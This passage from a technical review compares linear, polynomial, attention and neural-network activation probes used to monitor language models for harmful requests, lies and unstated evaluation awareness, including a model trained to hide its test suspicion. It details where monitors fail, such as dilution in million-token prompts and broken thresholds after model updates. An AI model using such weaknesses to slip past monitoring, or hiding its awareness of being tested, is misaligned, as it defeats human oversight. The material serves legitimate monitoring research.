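Averaging activations before probing can erase the kind of signal that a quadratic probe is meant to detect. Training a non-linear probe on single tokens and then applying it to averages also changes its input distribution, since averages vary less than single tokens. A comparison with a linear probe is fair only if the non-linear probe is trained and tested on the same kind of input.

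### Polynomials evaluated one degree at a time

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained polynomial probes to detect harmful requests. Their motive was partly cost. Most requests are easy to classify, so a monitor can use a cheap linear probe for those and save further computation for doubtful cases. They call their probe a truncated polynomial classifier, because it still works when one stops after any degree n:

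s_n(h) = b + w·h + Σ_{k=2…n} Σ_{r=1…R} λ_kr (u_kr·h)^k

Each term projects the activation onto one vector and raises the result to the power k. The experiments used powers up to five and R = 64 terms for each power. For an activation with 8,192 coordinates, each added degree would require 524,352 more parameters.

Oldfield and colleagues first train an ordinary logistic regression probe. They freeze its weights and fit the second-degree terms to improve its predictions, then freeze those and fit the third-degree terms, and so on. Training only the complete polynomial did not reliably produce good classifiers at the lower degrees. Freezing also keeps the first stage's score equal to the linear probe's, so the benefit of each added degree is easy to measure.

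The monitor first computes the linear score and converts it to a probability of harm. If the probability is below a cut-off τ or above 1 − τ, the monitor stops and gives its verdict. With τ = 0.1, for example, it stops at a probability of 0.95 but goes on to compute the second-degree terms at 0.6. On Gemma 3 27B, this procedure often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

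The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade detection. The table shows test F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. The neural-network probe has about as many parameters as the polynomial probe.

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
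|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, degree five | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The gains are larger for some kinds of harmful prompt, up to about 10% in accuracy. On Qwen3, the linear probe does better than the bilinear probe and the neural network.

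The bilinear probe is a restricted quadratic probe. Its score, hᵀAᵀAh, is a sum of squares with no negative weights, so it can increase with the size of a projection but not decrease. The probe would do poorly on a feature like "country" in the BlueDot puzzle, where texts that mention a country lie closer to zero. It still has the best result on Llama.

These comparisons are fair in one important respect, because Oldfield and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for the linear probe and kept the best, so they didn't compare the polynomial with a carelessly fitted direction. The second-degree terms can't simply correct a bad direction, because they have the same value at h and −h, whereas a linear correction changes sign. Third- and fifth-degree terms do change sign, so they could make up for some faults in the linear part.

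The shift from training data to test data mattered far more than the type of probe. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on held-out prompts from the training set, but by only 0.04 on the test set. Every probe in the table scored between 9 and 14 points lower on the test set than on the held-out prompts. A more flexible probe fitted the training distribution better but recovered little of that loss.

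A polynomial is supposed to be easier to interpret than a neural network, because each pair of coordinates makes a known contribution to the score. The second-degree probe on Gemma scored a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb at 18.11. The pairs of coordinates that raised this score most contributed about 0.005 each. The explanation is exact, but it is spread over so many small contributions that a person can't learn much from it, as Oldfield and colleagues concede.

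They had more than 200 times as many labelled prompts as SAD stages_oversight contains. They did not test small datasets, where they expect both polynomials and neural networks would need stronger penalties to avoid overfitting.

### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

A non-linear probe could use any of infinitely many functions, but a theorem gives a reason to prefer polynomials. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, begin with two language models that give identical output scores on every input. Each model computes these scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix. Their final activations may still be quite different, because a change to one model's matrix can cancel out a rotation or stretching of its activations.

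Lee and Kondor prove that the differences can't go much further than that. They assume that the final activations fill the whole space instead of lying in a flat part of it, and that neither matrix discards any direction. The activations of the two models must then be related by an invertible linear map. If the output layer also adds constants, a shift is possible too, which gives

h′ = Ah + t.

This is an affine change of coordinates. The argument is that if two sets of coordinates describe the same computation equally well, a finding about what the model represents shouldn't depend on which set the researcher uses. So if a family of probes contains a score, it should also contain that score rewritten in the new coordinates.

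The theorem concerns families of continuous scores that meet this requirement and two others. The family must be a linear space, meaning it contains all sums and multiples of its members. It must also have finite dimension, meaning every member is a weighted sum of the same finite list of functions. Apart from the family that contains only zero, the families that qualify are exactly the polynomials up to some fixed degree: all constants, all linear probes, all quadratics, and so on.

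Examples with a single coordinate x show why. Shifting x² gives (x + t)² = x² + 2tx + t², which is still a quadratic. But stretching the axis turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, so a family that contains eˣ must also contain these, and no finite list of functions can produce them all. The function max(0, x) has the same problem, because each shift moves its corner to a new position that requires another function.

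The result doesn't rule out neural-network probes, however. Networks with 128 hidden units are stable under a change of coordinates, since new weights and constants in the first layer can absorb A and t. They fail the requirement of a linear space, because the sum of two such networks generally needs 256 units. The probe that Lee and Kondor favour in practice, a linear part plus a single product of two projections, is also stable under changes of coordinates but fails the same requirement, because the sum of two products is generally not one product.

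Even when a neural network can represent the same score as a single-product probe, training may not reliably find it. On 29 coordinates derived from Pythia-70M, a small open model, Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates 20 times at random and retrained each probe. The single-product probe had an average AUROC of 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.0011 across the changes. A network with a matched number of parameters, which could have represented the same score each time, averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.1883.

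The exact symmetry also holds only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have other symmetries, which would permit other families of probes. Nguyen and colleagues' best probes for evaluation awareness read layers 23 and 24 of 80, so the theorem does not directly justify choosing a polynomial there.

### A twenty-point gain on subject–verb agreement

The largest reported gain is for subject-verb agreement, a label that is a product by construction. If singular is coded as +1 and plural as −1, multiplying the subject's code by the verb's gives +1 when both are singular or both are plural, and −1 when they disagree.

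Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair. They then trained different probes to predict agreement from these scores, and two more from the raw activations. The AUROCs for three sizes of Pythia were:

| Probe | Input | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60 scores | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
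| Full quadratic | 60 scores | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Single product | 60 scores | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Linear | Raw activations | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Bilinear | Raw activations | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

The single product beats the linear probe on the same scores by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points. The full quadratic overfit seriously, even with 4,000 training pairs, more than two for each of its 1,830 second-order coefficients. Its AUROC was at least 0.995 on the training pairs but 0.13 to 0.18 lower on new pairs, while the single product's AUROC fell by at most 0.03. A full quadratic on SAD activations, by contrast, would have about 84,000 coefficients per example.

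The gain is little evidence of how Pythia stores agreement. Each subject came from a different sentence than its verb, so the model never processed the two together and had no agreement to represent. The probe computed agreement itself by multiplying the model's separate representations of the subject's and verb's grammatical number.

A linear probe should have an AUROC of 0.5 on a product label if the four combinations are equally common. An imbalance would explain why Lee and Kondor measured about 0.74. If singular is coded as 1 and plural as −1, the sum of the two values is 2 for singular pairs, −2 for plural pairs and 0 for pairs that disagree. The AUROC of this sum is p, the share of agreeing pairs that are singular, so a linear probe would score roughly 0.74 if p were about three quarters. By the same reasoning, the AUROC of 0.829 that Nguyen and colleagues report for evaluation awareness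 doesn't by itself rule out a label that depends on a product.

The quadratic probe's advantage disappears on a feature that is already linear. On whether a word is singular or plural, a linear probe on Pythia-70M had a balanced accuracy of 0.919 and a full quadratic probe had 0.917. The linear probe took 38 seconds to train and the quadratic took 44 minutes. For labels that require three properties at once, such as a singular noun that is also the subject, second-degree terms raised AUROC by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and third-degree terms raised it by at most another 0.1.

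Labels that safety researchers care about can also depend on products. Lee and Kondor define a policy mismatch as either complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Whether a mismatch occurs depends on the product of the request's risk and the model's refusal. Given one linear score for each, their product reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear combination.

Using scores instead of raw activations would also suit small datasets. A researcher could train five linear probes to detect, for example, exam format, invented details, apparent stakes, signs of a real user and mentions of grading. A full quadratic on the five scores has only 15 second-order coefficients, and 400 items could plausibly be enough to estimate them. But it would detect only interactions between properties the researcher thought to include.

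### Deception

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared logistic regression with a second-degree truncated polynomial on lies told by language models. Both learned from 1,000 examples in DolusChat, a dataset of lies. For Mistral Small the lies were all fabrications, and for Gemma 2 27B they also included omissions and exaggerations. The probes then faced four test sets with other kinds of lie:

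- In Convincing Game, a model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as being human.
- In Gender Secret, it denies knowing the user's gender.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, it picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

The table shows AUROCs for activations taken 20% or 66% of the way through the model:

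| Model and depth | Probe | Convincing Game | Gender Secret | Harm-Pressure Choice | Harm-Pressure Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, 20% | Logistic | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small, 20% | Quadratic | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Small, 66% | Logistic | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small, 66% | Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 66% | Logistic | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
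| Gemma 2 27B, 66% | Quadratic | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The quadratic probe has a higher AUROC than the logistic probe in six of the twelve comparisons, but in only one of these, a gain from 0.67 to 0.69, was the logistic probe already above chance. In the other five, the logistic probe scored below 0.5, and the quadratic probe either stayed below 0.5 or rose to about chance. In the comparison where the logistic probe scored highest, at 0.84, the quadratic probe scored 17 points lower. Moustafa and colleagues call the gains from more expressive probes selective, and they ran no significance tests.

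The comparison may be unfair to the quadratic probe. Training uses activations from individual tokens, while testing uses the average activation over a response. Averaging the activations before scoring, instead of averaging the scores, changes the quadratic probe's result but not the logistic probe's. The quadratic probe may also have overfitted the 1,000 training examples.

Another result suggests that shape was not the main problem. Moustafa and colleagues asked each model afterwards whether its last response had been deceptive, and trained logistic probes on activations from this follow-up, using half of each test set. On the other half, the probes for Mistral had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on three of the four sets. These probes read different tokens and could learn the peculiarities of each set, so their scores are an optimistic upper bound. But they are linear, and they did far better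 than either probe trained on other kinds of lie.

### The importance of reasoning steps

Neural networks have a more consistent advantage in Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. A reasoning model solves a mathematics problem in many written steps, and some of them can be deleted without changing the answer. The probes had to tell the steps that are needed from the ones that aren't. They read activations averaged over the tokens of a step, with every layer's average as a separate part of the input. The accuracies on two collections of problems were:

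| Problems | Probe | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Linear | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.4% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| HARP | Neural network | 80.0% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| MATH-500 | Linear | 80.9% | 80.5% | 85.6% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| MATH-500 | Neural network | 83.8% | 80.5% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 82.8% |

On HARP, the network with 128 hidden units leads by 2.1 to 5.0 points. On MATH-500, it leads on three models, ties on one and loses by 2.1 points on another. HARP has 4,780 problems and MATH-500 has 500, so the network may need more data to show its advantage. The MATH-500 results also varied by one or two points between random splits.

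A linear probe can close part of the gap if it gets better input. When Nikankin and colleagues averaged the activations over layers as well as tokens, the neural network beat the linear probe on HARP by 2.7 to 6.2 points. Giving the linear probe each layer separately closed about a third to four fifths of that gap. Part of the apparent need for a non-linear probe therefore came from information lost in averaging.

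The remaining lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. Nikankin and colleagues trained each probe for 30 passes through the data and reported its best test accuracy from any pass, which favours probes whose accuracy fluctuates. They also searched over several network sizes, but describe no similar search over penalties for the linear probe. Still, the lead on all five models in HARP is the most consistent evidence here that a neural-network probe can detect something a linear probe misses when the label is not a constructed product.

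### Features on which linear probes are enough

Neural-network probes improve very little on linear probes for some other features. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares the two at detecting false answers in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their AUROCs differ by at most 0.01 in all 12 and by at most 0.005 in ten.

*MedProb* (2026) applies probes to models that answer questions about medical images. A neural-network probe raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% on one model and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% on another. Macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, changed more, falling from 82.3% to 71.3% on the first model and from 85.9% to 81.1% on the second.

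Using a non-linear probe also does not prevent failures when the language model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept each probe and its alarm threshold fixed while updating the model. The old threshold failed in eight of nine test cases for a linear probe and in seven of nine for a neural network. The network's AUROC changed by less than 0.01, so it still ranked inputs about as well as before, and resetting the threshold fixed both kinds of probe.

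### What a comparison on evaluation awareness would face

The main studies of evaluation awareness, including those by Nguyen and colleagues, Heidari and colleagues, Devbunova, and Donnelly and colleagues, use only linear probes. So no one has measured whether a non-linear probe would detect this feature better or worse, and results for deception or reasoning steps are only a rough guide.

Training both kinds of probe on part of SAD stages_oversight and testing them on the rest would probably reveal little. Noël's word-counting classifier predicts these labels with an AUROC of 0.993, so either kind of probe could score almost perfectly by detecting differences in wording. The test set would also be small. With 120 held-out items split evenly between the classes, an AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.036, several times larger than most of the differences found for hallucination.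 Scoring both probes on the same items would make the comparison less noisy, but a gain of 0.01 would still be hard to establish.

The best result from training on Simple Contrastive and testing on SAD is 0.816, which leaves more room for improvement. But this training set contains a shortcut that only a non-linear probe can use. Each text ends with a lettered answer, and "Yes" is sometimes (A) and sometimes (B). Let x be +1 if the assistant answers (A) and −1 if it answers (B), and let y be +1 if (A) stands for "Yes" and −1 if (B) does. The label is then exactly xy.

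A linear probe can predict this label only if the model has computed what the letter means and represents the result along some direction. A quadratic probe or a neural network could instead compute the label itself by multiplying features for the letter and the order of the choices. It would score perfectly in training without using anything the model represents about evaluation, and would probably fail on SAD prompts, which contain no lettered answer.

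The 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues avoid this problem because one member of each pair describes a user and the other describes an evaluator. But they provide only 32 activations, too few to fit even one product of two projections without a very strong penalty.

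## Probes that read a whole transcript

A probe that scores each token linearly can still be non-linear overall, depending on pooling, the step that combines the token scores into one score for the transcript. Averaging keeps the probe linear, but most other pooling rules don't. The choice matters most for long tasks, where only a few phrases may suggest a test.

### One strong token among a thousand

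Suppose a transcript has 1,000 tokens. A linear probe gives a score of 10 to one of them, perhaps the end of an obviously invented company name, and 0 to the other 999. Pooling rules differ widely in what they do with these scores:

| Pooling rule | Transcript score |
|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.01 |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 1 |
| Highest value of a moving average | 5 |
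| Attention, with strong weight on the token | 9.57 |
| Maximum | 10 |

The moving average in the table is half the current token's score plus half the previous moving average, so it jumps to 5 at the striking token and then declines.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two vectors: q sets each token's weight and v gives its score. For tokens with activations h₁ to h_T, the weights and the final score are

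α_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)

s = Σ_j α_j (v·h_j)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If q is zero, every token has weight 1/T and the probe takes a plain average. If q·h is 10 for the striking token and 0 for the others, that token's weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999), or about 0.957, which gives the 9.57 in the table.

An attention probe can still miss a high-scoring token in a very long transcript. Among a million tokens, the same token would have a weight of only about 0.022, and the transcript would score 0.22. Using the maximum token score instead produces more false alarms as transcripts get longer, because noise has more chances to produce a high score. If the scores of ordinary tokens were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, a cut-off of 4 would flag about 3% of ordinary transcripts with 1,000 tokens and practically all of those with a million. One compromise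 is to average scores within short windows before taking the maximum. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the noise by a factor of about three, but doesn't lower the score of a ten-token phrase that scores highly throughout.

### Linear at each token, non-linear overall

A probe that scores every token along one direction and takes the maximum is a non-linear function of the transcript. Suppose two short transcripts have the token scores (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the maximum is 10 for both. Averaging their activations position by position gives the token scores (5, 5), with a maximum of 5, but a probe that was linear in the whole transcript would give 10 again. If the maximum detected tests better than the average score did, the likely reason would be that most of the evidence is in a few tokens. The feature could still be linear and one-dimensional at each of those tokens.

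An attention probe also scores each token linearly. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which applies probes to a model of DNA, writes both the linear probe and the attention probe as a weighted sum of linear token scores. The weights are equal in the linear probe and depend on the input in the attention probe. For a single token the weight is always 1, so the attention probe reduces to the linear probe v·h.

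With several tokens, however, attention can do more than pick out the informative ones. Suppose a token with two signals, x and y, each 1 or −1, is next to a neutral token where both are 0. An attention head with q·h = x and v·h = y gives y/(1 + e^−x). A second head with both signs reversed gives −y/(1 + e^x). Their sum is y·tanh(x/2), which is positive exactly when x and y agree, so two heads can read a product label that no linear probe can read. A good score from an attention probe could therefore come from selecting tokens or from combining signals non-linearly. A fair baseline is a linear probe with the maximum or a window, which can select tokens but uses only one direction.

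*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another option, covariance pooling, which records how pairs of coordinates vary together across the tokens. Although this method uses products of coordinates, its success doesn't show that a feature is stored non-linearly, because it can also succeed on a one-dimensional feature. In the transcript with one striking token, for example, the variance of the scores is about 0.1, compared with 0 for a transcript without that token.

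### Cyberattack requests in million-token prompts

The effect of pooling is largest in work on misuse. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on long prompts in which a harmful request came before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. The ordinary long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

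| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, highest window average | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, maximum for each head | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

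The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The two linear probes give the clearest comparison. Kramár and colleagues train them in the same way and change only how they pool the token scores when they score a prompt. This change reduces the share of missed attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%, even though the token score is still linear. It also raises the false alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8.20% to 75.41%.

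The attention results are harder to attribute to pooling, because these probes first pass every activation through a small neural network, which makes them non-linear at each token as well as across tokens. Still, the ordinary attention probe's high miss rate is what one would expect if a million other tokens dilute the weight on the harmful ones. Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources, while the window came close using only short prompts.

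These results may not carry over to evaluation awareness. A request for a cyberattack is harmful wherever it appears in a prompt, so it makes sense to look for the single worst passage. But a model's suspicion that it is being tested can build up from many weak clues, or disappear once later text explains an odd detail. A probe that keeps only the highest score could also flag an ordinary coding session because it mentions a test suite once.

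The closest comparison for evaluation awareness comes from Heidari and colleagues, who could separate tests from ordinary prompts in Nemotron's middle layers only when they averaged over all tokens. They suggest that the model's later training may have spread the signal over more of the prompt. They leave a systematic comparison of pooling rules to future work.

### Simple pooling against learned attention

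Attention probes do not consistently beat simpler ones on texts of ordinary length. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were meant to detect conversations in which the model's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Attention did best on the development sets, with an average AUROC above 0.95, but it was only slightly better than plain averaging. Averaging worked best when there was little training data, and reading only the last token consistently worked poorly.

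In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on short synthetic requests and tested on real conversations with several turns:

| Probe for high-stakes conversations | AUROC on synthetic requests | AUROC on real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.993 | 0.774 |
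| Logistic regression, learned attention | 0.996 | 0.755 |

The attention probe scored slightly higher than the other whole-transcript probe on the kind of text it was trained on, and slightly lower on new text. Both did better on the real conversations than the two last-token probes, which scored about 0.69.

The probes ranked differently for sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false belief. On new material, a difference-of-means probe read at the last token did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two averaging probes did worst. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and usually differed only in the final word, so averaging diluted the one informative token. In one example, the attention probe had learned to put 38% of its weight on that token. The best pooling rule therefore depends on which tokens carry the evidence, and nobody has established this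 for evaluation awareness.

Changing the pooling rule after training can also worsen a probe's performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that directions fitted at the last token did worse in all six comparisons when the score was the maximum over all tokens. AUROC fell by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. A direction that works at one position may respond to something irrelevant at another, and taking the maximum selects the largest such response.

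### Training with a handful of positive examples

An attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as which features to detect, which is difficult when positive examples are scarce. Natural examples of stated evaluation awareness can be very scarce. Heidari and colleagues scored 3,000 Nemotron responses, and only five showed any sign of it.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with spam emails and with dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark. (The October 2026 paper is a later posting of work from a 2025 workshop.) They asked whether it helps to add many negative examples when only one to ten positive ones are available. The gains below are averages over the five best probes, compared with training on equal numbers of each class:

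| Task | Gain in AUROC with 1–10 positives | Gain in AUROC with 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, 1,750 negatives | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers, 340 negatives | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Text-message spam, after training on emails | 0.012 | −0.011 |

Extra negatives thus help most when positives are very scarce, and the benefit mostly disappears on a different kind of text.

Attention probes benefited less from this approach. On the email task, their AUROC was lower than that of other probes when negatives far outnumbered positives, though they often caught many positives when the classes were balanced. Part of the difference may come from training, because Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the rare class extra weight when training the linear probes but describe no such correction for the attention probes.

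*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in probes that predict a safety classifier's verdicts. With unbalanced classes, attention probes did consistently worse than a matched linear probe that averages over tokens. The paper attributes this to the rarity of positive examples, which gives the probe little pressure to find the right tokens. Balancing the classes helped substantially, but attention probes still did worse in the configurations tested.

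None of these tasks involves evaluation awareness, and spam is a much easier concept. But researchers also use very few examples, often just 16 pairs of prompts, to find a direction for evaluation awareness. These prompts are short introductory sentences, so an attention probe can learn almost nothing from them about where the clues lie in a long transcript.

### A model that marks tests without mentioning them

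Researchers who study whole transcripts need to know in which ones the model suspected a test, including those where it didn't mention its suspicion. They can't tell from the source of the prompt, because a model can fail to recognise a benchmark question or mistake a real request for a test. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this problem in November 2026 with a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a particular property so that they can study it under controlled conditions. They used the version of Qwen3.5-27B that puts a section sign in its answer when it recognises an evaluation.

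They built it in two stages. First, they generated 164,470 fictional documents about a company whose "X100" models add the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated, and trained Qwen on them. Qwen learned to add the sign but reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. Second, they had another model edit this reasoning out of Qwen's responses, and trained Qwen to produce the edited versions and to prefer them to the originals. In most experiments, a system prompt also told Qwen that it was an X100.

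The second stage removed most of the openly stated suspicion. On HarmBench, stated intent awareness fell from 14.0% of responses to 0.5%. Test-question awareness was harder to remove, and on MMLU it fell only from 34.5% to 17.0%.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations before it. They tested ten linear probes at eleven positions, from the first token of the user's message to the sixteenth token of the answer. All ten came from the original Qwen, so they could not have learned what the sign means. Four were differences in mean activation between prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe deployment or deny an evaluation. The other six came from reasoning in which the original model mentioned a test.

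At the last token before the reasoning begins, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets. This is below 0.692, the 95th percentile of the scores for 12 neutral directions whose layer was chosen in the same way. The four contrastive probes did not transfer, with medians between 0.445 and 0.555 at this position. Two other probes scored slightly higher at earlier positions, with medians of 0.687 at the first token of the user's message and 0.662 over its last ten tokens. But a probe at the first token has access to little more than the prompt's opening word, which happens to predict the sign on BBH.

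The signal also depended heavily on position. The table shows results for the probe that scored 0.661, from that position onwards. EvalAwareBench is a set of harmful requests to which researchers can add cues that suggest the model is being tested.

| Position | WildChat | EvalAwareBench | Median of four datasets | Neutral directions, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before reasoning | 0.794 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
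| Start of reasoning | 0.640 | 0.494 | 0.609 | 0.662 |
| 25% through | 0.506 | 0.469 | 0.516 | 0.551 |
| 50% through | 0.531 | 0.412 | 0.519 | 0.559 |
| 75% through | 0.542 | 0.384 | 0.491 | 0.549 |
| End of reasoning | 0.677 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.561 |
| Four tokens into the answer | 0.554 | 0.349 | 0.520 | 0.636 |

The probe's median exceeds the neutral benchmark only at the end of the reasoning, and only slightly.

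Differences between the columns don't reliably show how the model's suspicion rises and falls. The token just before the reasoning is the same in every response, but the token halfway through could be any word, which adds noise. The researchers also chose a separate layer for each position, so the rows compare different layers as well as different moments. The low scores on EvalAwareBench also suggest a problem for pooling. Where the AUROC is below 0.5, the direction tends to rank the responses backwards, so adding those token scores to the others could cancel a signal from earlier in the transcript.

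### Awareness that rises and falls

Even a perfect probe can miss awareness that comes and goes if it is read at only one position. Donnelly and colleagues define the sign so that it should appear if the model recognises an evaluation at any point. Suppose that in each aware response the model is suspicious for a quarter of its reasoning, at a random time, and the probe detects the suspicion perfectly while it lasts. At any fixed position, a quarter of the positives then score above every negative and the rest look like negatives, so the AUROC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Without noise, using the probe's maximum score over the reasoning would give an AUROC of 1.0.

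Weak scores at single positions could therefore equally mean that the signal is linear but brief, that it is non-linear, or that the probes were trained on the wrong text. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every reading came from one token or an average of ten. Nobody has yet published a test of whole-transcript pooling on this model.

Work on harmful responses suggests that pooling across tokens could help considerably. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes on seven reasoning models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. The average AUROC was 0.720 using only the most recent token, 0.913 when averaging across tokens and 0.925 when taking the maximum. The single-token score, a probability, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, which made any trend hard to see.

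These probes contain small neural networks, so they are non-linear at each token. They also keep the highest value so far of each of the network's internal coordinates and compute a score from all of them. This score can fall as well as rise, unlike the running maximum of a linear score. A running average can also fall, but it responds less and less to new tokens as the transcript grows.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained classifiers on how the probe's score changed over time, using features such as its trend, its variability and the timing of its peak. These classifiers helped most where the ordinary probe was weak. On one new dataset, the AUROC for Gemma-4-12B rose from 0.307 to 0.802 with a classifier trained on the probe's own training data, and to 0.933 with one trained on the new dataset. Reversing the original score would have given 0.693, so part of the first gain may come from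 correcting the score's sign.

The right pooling rule for evaluation awareness depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. The maximum score is suited to detecting whether the model suspected a test at any point. Scores from a window just before a particular action, such as declining to take a planted password, would be more informative about whether suspicion influenced that action.

Tests on the section-sign model can't yet show which rule works on long tasks. Under the X100 system prompt, the model's reasoning and answer together have a median length of less than 900 tokens on every dataset. The model also rarely uses the sign when it works as an agent with tools. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, it never produced the sign under that prompt, and it produced the sign in 6.3% of tasks when the prompt also stated that it was being evaluated.

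## Translating activations into text

A probe outputs a number for something researchers chose to detect before training it. A probe trained to separate "test" from "deployment" can't show whether a model represents its input as a safety test in particular. A language model that describes activations in words could show this, because it can write any sentence. The leading method of this kind is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to look for unverbalised evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

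### From an activation to a description and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector, ĥ, that should be as close as possible to h. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that the reconstructor is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Researchers therefore can't check a description directly, so they test whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.

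Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation into the verbaliser's prompt in place of the vector for one token. The prompt contains neither the original transcript nor a question about it. At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would use to predict the next word. They then train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

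Reinforcement learning then replaces imitation. The verbaliser writes descriptions for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor turns each description into a vector. The verbaliser's reward is higher when ‖h − ĥ‖² is smaller, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce this error. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style helps keep the text readable. In early runs without the imitation stage, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

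The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Imitation alone reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

An NLA is non-linear because its verbaliser is a complete language model. The verbaliser could combine two signals in a way that no weighted sum can, but it could also add conclusions that aren't in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may be able to read non-linearly stored information that a linear probe would miss, but they don't demonstrate this.

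Training the NLA also requires no labels that distinguish tests from deployment. Researchers need a definition of awareness to count the descriptions that mention it, but they can change that definition later without retraining the NLA. For example, they could count suspicions of capability tests and safety tests separately.

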